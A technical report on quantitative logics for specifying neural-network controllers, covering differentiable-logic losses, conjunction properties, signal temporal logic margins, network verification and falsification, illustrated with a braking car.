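# Quantitative, differential and linear logics for specifying neural networks and dynamical systems

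## What a specification of a learned controller has to say

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Software engineers have long written specifications as logical formulas that are either true or false of a given program. This is harder for neural networks that steer machines, for two reasons. First, engineers train a network by adjusting it to improve a number, and a result of "false" doesn't show which adjustments would help. Second, the machine moves continuously, so the specification has to cover every instant, not only the moments when the computer acts.

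Several families of logic deal with one or the other of these difficulties. Differentiable logics, signal temporal logic and quantitative linear logic give a formula a numerical value. Differential dynamic logic keeps formulas either true or false, but allows differential equations inside them. All of these logics build on the same basic picture of a network, a physical system and the loop that joins the two.

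### The network, the physics and the loop

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The entries of the matrices and vectors are the network's weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and an optimiser shifts the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure does not enforce a general rule. According to Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, the biggest obstacle to verification is that most networks do not learn the desired property from the data.

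A dynamical system is a state that changes over time according to a fixed law. Here the state is a list of numbers, and the law is a differential equation that gives their rates of change. A controller acts on the system by setting one of the quantities in the equation. With a learned controller, sensors read the state at regular intervals, and a network f computes an action from each reading. That action stays in force until the next reading. If x_t is the state at reading t, and P is the function that takes a state and an action to the state one interval later, then x_{t+1} = P(x_t, f(x_t)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for such loops.

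The running example is a car that drives straight towards a standing obstacle. Its state consists of the gap d to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration. Every T = 0.5 s, a network takes d and v as input and outputs an acceleration between −b = −5 m/s² (full braking) and A = 2 m/s². The car holds this acceleration until the next output, except that a braking car stays still once its speed reaches zero. The requirement is that the gap never falls below 0.

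That sentence is still incomplete because it doesn't say where the car may start. Full braking from 20 m/s takes v²/(2b) = 40 m, so a car that starts at this speed 30 m from the obstacle will hit it whatever the network does. A usable specification therefore includes a condition on the starting states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a fuller list for systems of this kind: initial states, equations of motion, admissible disturbances, the network, a time step, a time horizon, goal states and unsafe states. For the car, the time horizon should be infinite. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, require the same for adaptive cruise control, whose safety must not depend on the length of the trip.

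### Perturbation robustness and safety

Perturbation robustness means that small changes of the input cause only small changes of the output. Ślusarz and colleagues define it around a chosen point x̂, with two constants ε and δ:

for all x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars denote a distance, such as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For the car, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 would mean that a sensor error of up to 0.1 in either reading shifts the chosen acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². The definition is local, so a network can satisfy it at every training example and violate it at points between them.

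Safety means that the system never reaches a bad state. For the car, the bad states are those with d below 0. The literature on network verification also uses the word in a narrower sense that involves no physics. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety property of a network as a requirement that its outputs stay in a safe region for all inputs in some domain.

Perturbation robustness is an open-loop property, which concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Safety, as the term is used from here on, is a closed-loop property, which concerns the network together with the physical system it steers. An open-loop property does not by itself guarantee a closed-loop one. For example, a network that outputs 2 m/s² for every input is perfectly robust to perturbation, with δ = 0, but it drives the car into the obstacle. Proving that the network follows a braking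 rule is also not enough if the rule doesn't account for stopping distance. Even if someone proves that the network brakes with full force whenever the gap is under 10 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. If it starts braking at exactly 10 m, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

A network can also be safe without being robust to small changes in its input. For example, a network that coasts until the last safe moment and then brakes fully can be safe with exact sensors, even though a tiny difference in the gap near the switching point changes its output by 5 m/s².

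A less artificial example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed an early version of its large decision table into 45 small networks, which became a standard test for network verification. Most of the properties tested were open-loop, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, immediate response to every command, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded the states to a grid, worked backwards from near-collisions to the states that could lead to them, and then simulated the original networks from the starting states they had found. This usually produced a real counterexample in under a minute. In one, the aircraft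 was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

Random testing finds such cases slowly. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, an average of about 17 in every 1.5 million were unsafe. All of these involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, while the backward search also found collisions where the two speeds were much closer. The result concerns the network compression of a prototype and does not show that any deployed system is unsafe.

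An open-loop property can still be enough for a safety argument if someone derives it from the physics. At 20 m/s, half a second of full acceleration moves the car 10.25 m and brings it to 21 m/s, and it then needs another 44.1 m to stop. Full acceleration is therefore acceptable at this speed only if the gap is at least 54.35 m. In general, after half a second of the chosen acceleration, the car must still be able to stop in the gap that remains. If the network meets this condition in every state from which the car can stop, then the car will also be in such a state at the next reading, and at every reading after that.

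Sirman and colleagues used this kind of argument to build a medical controller. Their network doses the antibiotic vancomycin, whose concentration in the patient's blood must never exceed a toxic limit. The network must keep the present concentration plus the peak added by the next dose within that limit. A proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, extends this single-dose condition to any number of doses, provided that each dose has time to peak before the next. The guarantee holds for a deliberately simple model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume.

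### Training, verifying and monitoring

Engineers use a specification of a learned controller to train the network, to verify it afterwards and to monitor it in operation. Training turns the specification's formula into a loss, so the formula's value must be a number with a usable gradient. Verification needs a definite answer that covers infinitely many inputs. A monitor checks only one situation at a time, but it must finish before the next action is due. Much of the variety among the logics comes from these different requirements.

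A network verifier proves that an input-output property holds for all inputs in a region, or finds a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), sets out the standard form of the task. The verifier receives a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. It either reports that the property holds or fails, or reaches no answer in time. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

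The verifier that placed first in 2026, α,β-CROWN, works by bounding and splitting. One property to prove is that the car's network outputs less than −4 m/s² for all gaps from 0 to 10 m and all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. As Li and colleagues explain, the tool encloses each nonlinear step of the network between linear bounds and combines them into one linear bound for the whole network over this box of inputs. The largest value of a linear function on a box is easy to compute. If it is below −4, the proof is complete. If it is, say, −3.2, the bound may be too loose, so the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where the linear bounds are tighter, and tries again. Graphics processors handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

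Proofs of this kind often assume exact real numbers, but the running network uses rounded ones, so Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. They concede that for cases very close to the boundary, every verdict depends on the software that runs the network.

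The newest verifiers are slightly less limited than Sirman and colleagues suggest when they describe verifiers as taking no account of physics and handling only linear conditions on a single input-output relation. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the network and the equations of motion as one combined function, which turns a property of one step of the loop into an input-output property. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also allows nonlinear operations and several networks at once. Verifying many steps together is still difficult because the approximation errors accumulate, and a guarantee for unlimited time still requires an argument like the one about stopping distance.

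Monitoring applies the specification while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method that Teuber and colleagues use, produces a formula over the values before and after a controller's decision. The formula is true exactly when the safety proof allows the decision. A car with such a monitor could brake fully whenever the network's choice fails the check. The physical model's assumptions also need monitoring. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 m to about 67 m, and a proof based on 5 m/s² no longer applies.

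### The interest from AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this sort for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposal needs a language for specifications, but working out what to write in that language may well be harder. The car's requirement fits in one inequality, while a rule against harming people would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise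 in general.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of the programme's theory projects is "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey. Both also helped create quantitative linear logic, which was presented in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) with ARIA's support.

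The programme has changed direction since it began in mid-2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), its then director, David Dalrymple, explained why ARIA had cancelled the machine learning part: general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive anyway. In the programme thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), his successor, Nora Ammann, moves the £18m set aside for that part to mathematical tools and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. By then ARIA had already dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and it has since backed eight security projects with £22m. Learned controllers are thus less prominent among the applications, though Ammann still includes them among the things the programme's modelling languages must be able to express. The programme is due to end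 in late 2027.

### Names that look alike

The names of the logics in this field are easy to confuse, and their abbreviations even more so. Ślusarz and colleagues write DL for differentiable logics, while dL stands for differential dynamic logic.

| Name | What it is | What the adjective refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable logic | A translation of formulas into functions with usable gradients, for training networks | The functions, which have derivatives |
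| Differential dynamic logic (dL) | A logic for proving properties of programs that contain differential equations | The differential equations |
| Differential linear logic | An extension of linear logic with a way to differentiate proofs | The derivative of a proof |
| Linear logic | A logic in which an assumption is a resource that a proof may not freely copy or drop | The single use of each assumption |
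| Linear temporal logic | A logic of events in sequence, with operators such as "always" and "until" | Time as one line without branches |

"Quantitative linear logic" has two meanings. Capucci and colleagues use it for a logic whose proofs themselves have a value, and they note that others had already used the phrase for numerical models of ordinary linear logic, where a statement is still either provable or not. "Robustness" is also ambiguous. In signal temporal logic it means the number by which a behaviour satisfies or violates a specification, which this report calls the margin. A car that stops 3 m short of the obstacle meets its requirement with a margin of 3 m, even if its network is very sensitive to sensor errors.

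## Turning a formula into a training loss

Networks rarely learn a rule from data alone, so engineers can add the rule to the training. They do this with a differentiable logic, which translates each formula into a function of the network's outputs, called the logical loss.

### From formula to changed weights

The earlier rule that the car must brake hard within 10 m of the obstacle contains the comparison a ≤ −4, where a is the network's output in m/s². DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, translates a comparison r ≤ s into max(r − s, 0), the amount by which r exceeds s. For the car, this is max(a + 4, 0). An output of −3.2 gives a loss of 0.8, and any output of −4 or below gives a loss of 0.

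The rule should hold around the training examples too, and not only at them. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, therefore use a training objective with two terms. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all examples (x̂, ŷ), of

prediction loss(ŷ, f_θ(x̂)) + λ · max ⟦φ⟧(ŷ, f_θ(x)), with the maximum taken over all x such that ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε.

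Here ŷ is the desired output for the input x̂, and ⟦φ⟧ is the logical loss of the formula φ. The first term measures how badly the network fits the example. The second measures the worst violation of the rule in a small box around x̂. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Flinkow and colleagues choose it in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that neither term dominates.

Computing that maximum exactly at every training step would take far too long. Projected gradient descent approximates it. The method keeps the weights fixed and changes the input: it computes the gradient of the logical loss with respect to the input and moves the input a short step in the direction in which the loss rises. If this takes the input out of the box, the method puts it back at the nearest point inside. Then it repeats the step. (Despite the name, the search for a worst input goes uphill.)

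To illustrate both halves of the procedure, suppose a tiny network ignores the gap and computes a = w·v + c, with w = −0.2 and c = −0.2. The training example has a speed of 15 m/s, and ε is 1, so the box covers speeds from 14 to 16 m/s. At 15 m/s the output is −3.2 and the loss is 0.8. The loss rises as the speed falls, so the search moves down in steps of 0.4, first to 14.6 and then to 14.2. The next step would reach 13.8, which is outside the box, so the search uses 14, the nearest speed inside it. There the output is −3.0 and the loss is 1.0.

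Now the input stays fixed at 14 m/s and the weights change. A small increase in w raises the loss by 14 times that increase, and a small increase in c raises the loss by the same amount as c, so the gradient is (14, 1). With a step size of 0.001, the optimiser lowers w to −0.214 and c to −0.201. The output at 14 m/s drops to about −3.2 and the loss to about 0.8. The prediction loss adds its own gradient to the same update.

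In a real network the loss has many peaks, and the search can get stuck on a low one. Flinkow and colleagues note that the search is not guaranteed to find a violation where one exists, and that how well it works depends on the loss.

### Connectives as arithmetic

Most specifications join several comparisons. Perturbation robustness, for example, limits both how far the output can rise and how far it can fall. DL2 translates "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication. Its losses are never negative, so a sum is 0 only if both parts are 0. A product is 0 if either part is 0.

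Fuzzy logics use truth degrees from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so training can minimise 1 minus the truth degree. Comparisons between real numbers need scaling to fit this range. One way to score a statement like 5 ≤ 3 is to divide the excess by the sum of the two numbers and subtract the result from 1. Here the excess is 2 and the sum is 8, so this false statement has a truth degree of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

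The table follows the definitions in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). In the DL2 row, a and b are losses, where 0 means true. In the other rows, they are truth degrees.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | a + b | a × b | none in the original; max(b − a, 0) in Affeldt and colleagues' extension |
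| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − ((1 − b)^p − (1 − a)^p)^(1/p) |

Yager's connectives have a hardness parameter p. At p = 1 they equal Łukasiewicz's, and as p grows they approach minimum and maximum. All four fuzzy logics also have minimum and maximum as a second "and" and "or", but Flinkow and colleagues train with the versions in the table. The definition of implication varies more between papers. Ślusarz and colleagues use max(1 − a, b) for Gödel and 1 − a + a × b for product, so two results about "Gödel logic" may concern different formulas.

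DL2 has no operation for "not". Every satisfied formula has a loss of 0, so 3 ≤ 5 and 3 ≤ 3.001 have the same loss, and no function of that loss can recover how far each is from being false. Instead, DL2 pushes "not" down to the comparisons, where "not r ≤ s" becomes s < r. A strict comparison has the same loss as a non-strict one, plus a fixed amount if the two sides are exactly equal. The loss jumps by that amount at equality, so the extra term has no useful gradient.

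DL2 has no negation operator, so it rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". The rule "if d ≤ 10, then a ≤ −4" becomes "d > 10 or a ≤ −4". When the gap d is 8 m and the output a is −3.2, the loss is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. At 9.9 m, the same output has a loss of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The car breaks the rule by just as much in both cases, but the gradient that would correct its output is twenty times smaller near the edge of the rule's range.

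Affeldt and colleagues' implication avoids this, with a loss of 0.8 in both cases, but it can give a positive loss when the network hasn't broken the rule. At a gap of 10.5 m, the rule doesn't apply because the premise fails by 0.5. The conclusion fails by 0.8, so the loss is still 0.3.

### Where the gradient disappears

Two connectives can have almost the same value and still train a network very differently. The next table shows the fuzzy conjunctions for two pairs of truth degrees. The slopes are the rates at which a conjunction's value rises with its first and second parts.

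| Logic | 0.9 and 0.4 | Slopes | 0.4 and 0.5 | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.39 | 0.16 and 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.77 and 0.64 |

A Gödel conjunction takes the minimum of its requirements' truth values, so its gradient comes only from the least satisfied one. With a hundred requirements, the other 99 have no influence on an update until one of them becomes the worst. A disjunction takes the maximum, so only the alternative closest to being true gets any gradient. The logical loss does not train the network toward any other alternative, even one that would be easier to satisfy in the end.

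Łukasiewicz's conjunction has an equal gradient for both parts when their truth degrees add up to more than 1, but it is flat below that. For ten requirements, the average truth degree has to exceed 0.9 before any gradient appears, which makes the conjunction poorly suited to training a network that starts out violating most of them. Yager's conjunction has a similar flat region.

The product is never flat when all the truth degrees are positive, but its slope with respect to each one is the product of the others. With ten requirements at 0.5 each, every slope is about 0.002.

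Implications also have flat regions. In the table's fuzzy logics, "if a then b" equals 1 whenever a ≤ b, and Flinkow and colleagues point out that its gradient vanishes there.

DL2 translates "and" as addition, whose slope is always 1 in each term, so the trouble comes only from the comparisons, whose loss is flat wherever they hold. Nothing is left to correct there, but the search for the worst input still needs a slope to follow. Suppose the network outputs −4.3 m/s² at 15 m/s and −3.9 at 14 m/s, and that the second output breaks the rule. A search that starts at 15 m/s finds a loss of 0 and a slope of 0, so it has no direction to go in and misses the violation. Flinkow and colleagues suspect this is one reason DL2 does worse in some of their tests than logics whose loss keeps falling below 0 as a formula holds by a wider margin.

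### Three properties that no conjunction can combine

The trouble with the minimum has a name that comes from control engineering. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call it the shadowing problem: one part of a conjunction improves, but the value of the whole doesn't show it. They propose a property called shadow-lifting to rule this out. Let A be a conjunction of M terms with values r₁, …, r_M, where higher means more nearly true. A is shadow-lifting if, for every number r other than 0 and every i,

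∂A/∂r_i > 0 at the point r₁ = … = r_M = r.

The definition requires the slopes to be positive only where all terms are equal, and it allows a term to have no influence elsewhere. Flinkow and colleagues use the same word for a stronger property, which requires the operation to be differentiable and strictly increasing in every term.

Idempotence and associativity also seem natural properties for "and". Idempotence means that "x and x" has the same value as x, so stating a requirement twice changes nothing. Associativity means that how three or more requirements are grouped doesn't matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas found that no conjunction can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

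With the stronger definition, the proof takes a few lines. Write the operation as x·y. By associativity and then idempotence,

x·(x·y) = (x·x)·y = x·y.

So x·(x·y) = x·y. A strictly increasing operation gives different results for different second terms, so x·y = y. The same argument applies to the first term: (x·y)·y = x·(y·y) = x·y, so x·y = x. Therefore x = y for any two numbers x and y, which is absurd.

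This proof doesn't cover the original definition, because the proof compares values that may lie far apart. Varnai and Dimarogonas instead compare the triples (1, 1, 1 + h) and (1, 1 + h, 1 + h), where h is a tiny positive number. In each triple, the two equal terms can be grouped, and idempotence merges them into one. Both triples reduce to the pair (1, 1 + h), so they have the same value. But the second triple has a larger middle term, so under shadow-lifting its value should be higher.

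Their remark stops there. The last step also requires the conjunction to be differentiable at (1, 1, 1) as a function of all three terms together. Near that point, its value is then 1 plus the sum of each slope times the change in its term, up to an error much smaller than h. The values at the two triples therefore differ by about h times the middle slope, which is positive, and this completes the contradiction.

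Ślusarz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the original proof fails in their framework, and they left the claim as a conjecture. Papers by Affeldt and colleagues and by Flinkow and colleagues now cite the claim as proved, though both share an author with the 2023 paper.

A conjunction can have any two of the three properties. The average of two numbers, for instance, is idempotent and shadow-lifting but not associative. Averaging 0 with 0, then the result with 1, gives 0.5, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25. The conjunctions in use divide up as follows.

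| Conjunction | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz and Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product and DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's own | yes | no | yes |

Each gap causes a practical problem. In DL2, a requirement with a loss of 0.8 that appears twice in a specification contributes 1.6, so an accidental repetition doubles its weight in training. A conjunction that isn't associative has to take all its terms at once, because adding brackets would change the loss. The smooth conjunction that Varnai and Dimarogonas built for signal temporal logic has this limitation. The soft versions of quantitative linear logic replace minimum and maximum, the hard connectives, with smooth approximations, and a hardness parameter sets how close these come. The soft connectives are associative and shadow-lifting, but they miss idempotence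 by an amount that is fixed for a given hardness and shrinks as the hardness grows.

### What a small loss means

According to Flinkow and colleagues, the DL2 paper proves that a formula holds if and only if its loss is 0. This is a form of adequacy, a proven link between the value of a loss and the satisfaction of the specification. But training often ends with a small positive loss, such as 0.01, and this result doesn't explain how to interpret one.

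One reason is that the training objective adds two goals that may conflict. Suppose the data come from a driver who braked at 3 m/s² where the rule requires at least 4, and the prediction loss is the squared error. Training then minimises (a + 3)² + λ·max(a + 4, 0). With λ = 1, the minimum is at a = −3.5, so the network violates the rule by 0.5 even when the optimiser finds the exact minimum. The output reaches −4 only if λ is at least 2.

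The loss value is also hard to interpret. If a conjunction of a hundred comparisons has a loss of 0.01, one of them may fail by 0.01 or all of them by 0.0001. The range is wider for a disjunction. A loss of 0.01 can come from two alternatives that both fail by 0.1, or from one that fails by 10 and another that fails by 0.001. If both fail by 3, the loss is 9, which is higher than the loss of either alternative alone. The loss also depends on the choice of units. Measuring acceleration in cm/s² instead of m/s² multiplies the loss of one comparison by 100 and that of a disjunction of two by 10,000.

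An average loss of exactly 0 during training isn't a proof either, because it covers only the inputs the search tried. A bound that turned a measured loss into a guarantee would be very useful, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, since verifying a network takes much more computation than evaluating its loss.

In some fuzzy logics, even a truth degree of 1 doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the formula. In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" adds the truth degrees and caps the sum at 1. Two alternatives with degrees 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give a disjunction of degree 1, although the network satisfies neither. A network trained on this disjunction can reach a logical loss of 0 without ever satisfying it. Yager's disjunction with p = 2 has the same defect, for example when both degrees are 0.8. Product logic avoids it because its "or" reaches 1 only if one of the alternatives does.

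### A common language and machine-checked proofs

Until 2023, these logics were hard to compare because each had its own language. DL2 handled "for all inputs" outside its formulas. Varnai and Dimarogonas covered only the connectives, and fuzzy logics could not express perturbation robustness, which involves vectors and a function between them. Ślusarz and colleagues replaced these with a single language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics. It has numbers, vectors, networks, connectives and quantifiers, and its types rule out mistakes such as asking for the third output of a network with only one.

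When a formula is translated into a loss, function application and access to a vector's entries work the same way for every logic, but each logic defines its own range of truth values, comparisons and connectives. An engineer can thus write the perturbation robustness property once and obtain a DL2, Gödel or product loss from it. Ślusarz and colleagues implemented this in Vehicle, a specification tool that can also pass properties to network verifiers. They reversed DL2's sign so that a higher value means "more nearly true" in every logic, so DL2 formulas can differ in sign between papers.

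The common language also let Ślusarz and colleagues check whether each logic is sound. They call a logic sound if every formula that gets the value "true" has a proof in LJ, a standard system of proof rules by Gerhard Gentzen. They proved soundness for DL2, Gödel and product logic, but their method failed for Łukasiewicz and Yager. In all the fuzzy logics, some formulas that have a proof do not get the value "true". For example, "not 5 ≤ 3" is true and easy to prove, but 5 ≤ 3 has a truth degree of 0.75, so its negation gets only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Training on such a formula would penalise a network for a statement that is already true.

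It is easy to make mistakes in proofs that cover so many cases of so many formulas, and a group that includes Ślusarz moved the comparison into the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq. A first version appeared at a conference in 2024, and Affeldt and colleagues' 2026 paper extends it considerably. In their encoding, each formula carries a record of which connectives its logic defines, so nobody can accidentally write a negation in DL2.

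The work showed that some definitions in the earlier paper needed repair. That paper had extended fuzzy logics with comparisons but gave no proof that the scaled values stayed between 0 and 1, which had seemed obvious. The work also exposed gaps in Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof that their own conjunction is shadow-lifting. The proof left out cases and didn't mention that it relies on L'Hôpital's rule, which finds the limit of a quotient when both its parts tend to 0. Affeldt and colleagues completed the proof, confirming that the conjunction is shadow-lifting, and added the rule to Rocq's mathematical library, which had no version of it.

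The 2026 paper also compares the logics as algebras. It tests whether "and" and "if … then" satisfy the condition logicians expect, that "a and b" is at most as true as c exactly when b is at most as true as "if a then c". Once "and" is fixed, this condition determines the implication, which for DL2 is max(b − a, 0). All four fuzzy logics and the extended DL2 satisfy it. Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction doesn't, because it isn't associative, although its limit at infinite hardness, the ordinary minimum, does. Affeldt and colleagues also give DL2 its first system of proof rules, with a machine-checked proof that the rules are sound.

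They consider product logic and DL2 the most promising of the logics they compared for combining good algebraic properties, shadow-lifting and sound proof rules. Their formalisation has limits that matter for training. It checks shadow-lifting only for "and", leaves the negative results on shadow-lifting to paper proofs, and drops the quantifiers that the 2023 language had introduced. The machine-checked results therefore cover the connectives at a single input, but not the claim that a rule holds for all inputs in a box.

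## Signal temporal logic: measuring how well a trajectory complies

The losses described so far measure a network's output at a single moment. The car's requirement covers a whole drive, in which the network acts many times and the gap keeps changing between its actions. Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). Its formulas describe signals, functions that give the system's state x(t) at every time t. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL by adding real-valued signals to an existing logic of timed events. At first, STL formulas were only true or false. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) set out the numerical reading used here, in which each formula has a margin.

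### Two meanings for each formula

The basic formulas are comparisons of the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state. For example, "the gap is at least 2 m" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0, where d is the gap in metres. Each of the operators G (always), F (eventually) and U (until) has a time interval [a, b], measured in seconds from the current time t.

| Formula | True at time t if | Margin ρ at time t |
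|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| G_[a,b] φ | φ is true at every t′ from t + a to t + b | infimum of ρ(φ, t′) over these t′ |
| F_[a,b] φ | φ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b | supremum of ρ(φ, t′) over these t′ |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ at every t″ from t to t′ | supremum over t′ of min(ρ(ψ, t′), infimum of ρ(φ, t″)) |

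The infimum of a set of values is the largest number that no value falls below, and the supremum is the smallest number that no value exceeds. They equal the minimum and maximum when those exist.

Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m and brakes fully. The gap is d(t) = 45 − 20t + 2.5t² until the car stops after 4 s, having travelled 40 m. Over a 10 s drive, "always d ≥ 0" has a margin of 5 m, the smallest value of d, and "always d ≥ 2" has a margin of 3 m. The formula F_[0,5] (v ≤ 1) requires the car to slow to 1 m/s within 5 s. Its margin is the largest value of 1 − v in that time, which is 1 m/s. With a limit of 3 s the margin is −4 m/s, because the car is still moving at 5 m/s at 3 s.

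"Until" combines both kinds of search. The formula (d ≥ 2) U_[0,5] (v ≤ 1) requires the gap to stay at 2 m or more until the car has slowed to 1 m/s. At t′ = 3 s, 1 − v is −4 and the lowest value of d − 2 so far is 5.5, so the score is −4, the smaller of the two. At t′ = 4 s, the two values are 1 and 3, so the score is 1. No other time scores higher, so the margin is 1.

### What the margin guarantees

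A signal satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved this for metric temporal logic, an older logic with the same temporal operators, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. If the margin is exactly 0, the signal may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, when the gap is 5 m, "d ≥ 5" and its negation both have margin 0, but only the first is true.

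They also proved how much disturbance a verdict can survive. If x has a margin ε other than 0, then every signal x′ with

sup_t ‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ < |ε|

gets the same verdict as x. The signals x′ form a tube of radius |ε| around x. In the car's case, a gust of wind or a worn tyre cannot break "always d ≥ 2" as long as it changes the gap by less than 3 m at every moment.

The theorem assumes that each comparison's value is the distance from the present state to the nearest state where the comparison changes its truth value. This holds for d − 2 but not for the stopping condition v² ≤ 2bd, written as 10d − v² ≥ 0. At a gap of 45 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the stopping condition's value is 50, but the gap has to shrink by only 5 m to bring it to 0. Donzé and Maler's version of the theorem allows any comparison, but it bounds the change in h(x(t)), not the change in the state. Converting this bound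 to metres takes a separate calculation.

The guarantee can also greatly underestimate how much a signal can change without violating the formula. Every signal satisfies "always (d ≤ 5 or d ≥ 5)", but a car parked 5 m from the obstacle satisfies it with margin 0. Fainekos and Pappas attribute most of this underestimation to "or", "eventually" and "until". For a satisfied formula built only from comparisons, "and" and "always", the margin is the exact distance to the nearest violating signal.

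Margins measure tolerance to changes in value, but not to changes in timing. The braking car reaches 1 m/s after 3.8 s. F_[0,4] (v ≤ 1) and F_[0,10] (v ≤ 1) have the same margin, although the car barely meets the first deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second quantity, which measures how many seconds events can shift before the verdict changes. It is 0.2 s for the first formula and 6.2 s for the second.

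### Searching for violations

The margin falls as a trajectory gets closer to a violation, so it can guide a search for one. Engineers call this search falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual setup. A simulator takes an initial state and an input signal and returns a trajectory, and the algorithm searches for the initial state and input signal that minimise the trajectory's margin. An input signal could be any function of time, so the search typically considers only signals that a few numbers can describe, such as throttle and brake positions at evenly spaced times with straight lines between them. The search stops at the first negative margin, because that trajectory is a counterexample.

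Suppose the car's network has learned to coast while the gap exceeds the stopping distance by more than 5 m and to brake fully otherwise. At 20 m/s, it brakes when the reading is 45 m or less. If the first reading is 54 m, the car coasts for half a second, brakes at 44 m and stops 4 m short of the obstacle. A search that lowers the initial gap from 54 m finds a margin of 2 m at 52 m, 0 at 50 m and −1 m, a violation, at 49 m.

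A search that starts at 44 m fails to find a counterexample. The network brakes at once, and the margin falls steadily as the gap shrinks, reaching 0 at 40 m, the smallest gap from which the car can stop. The search ends there, although there is a counterexample a few metres away in the other direction.

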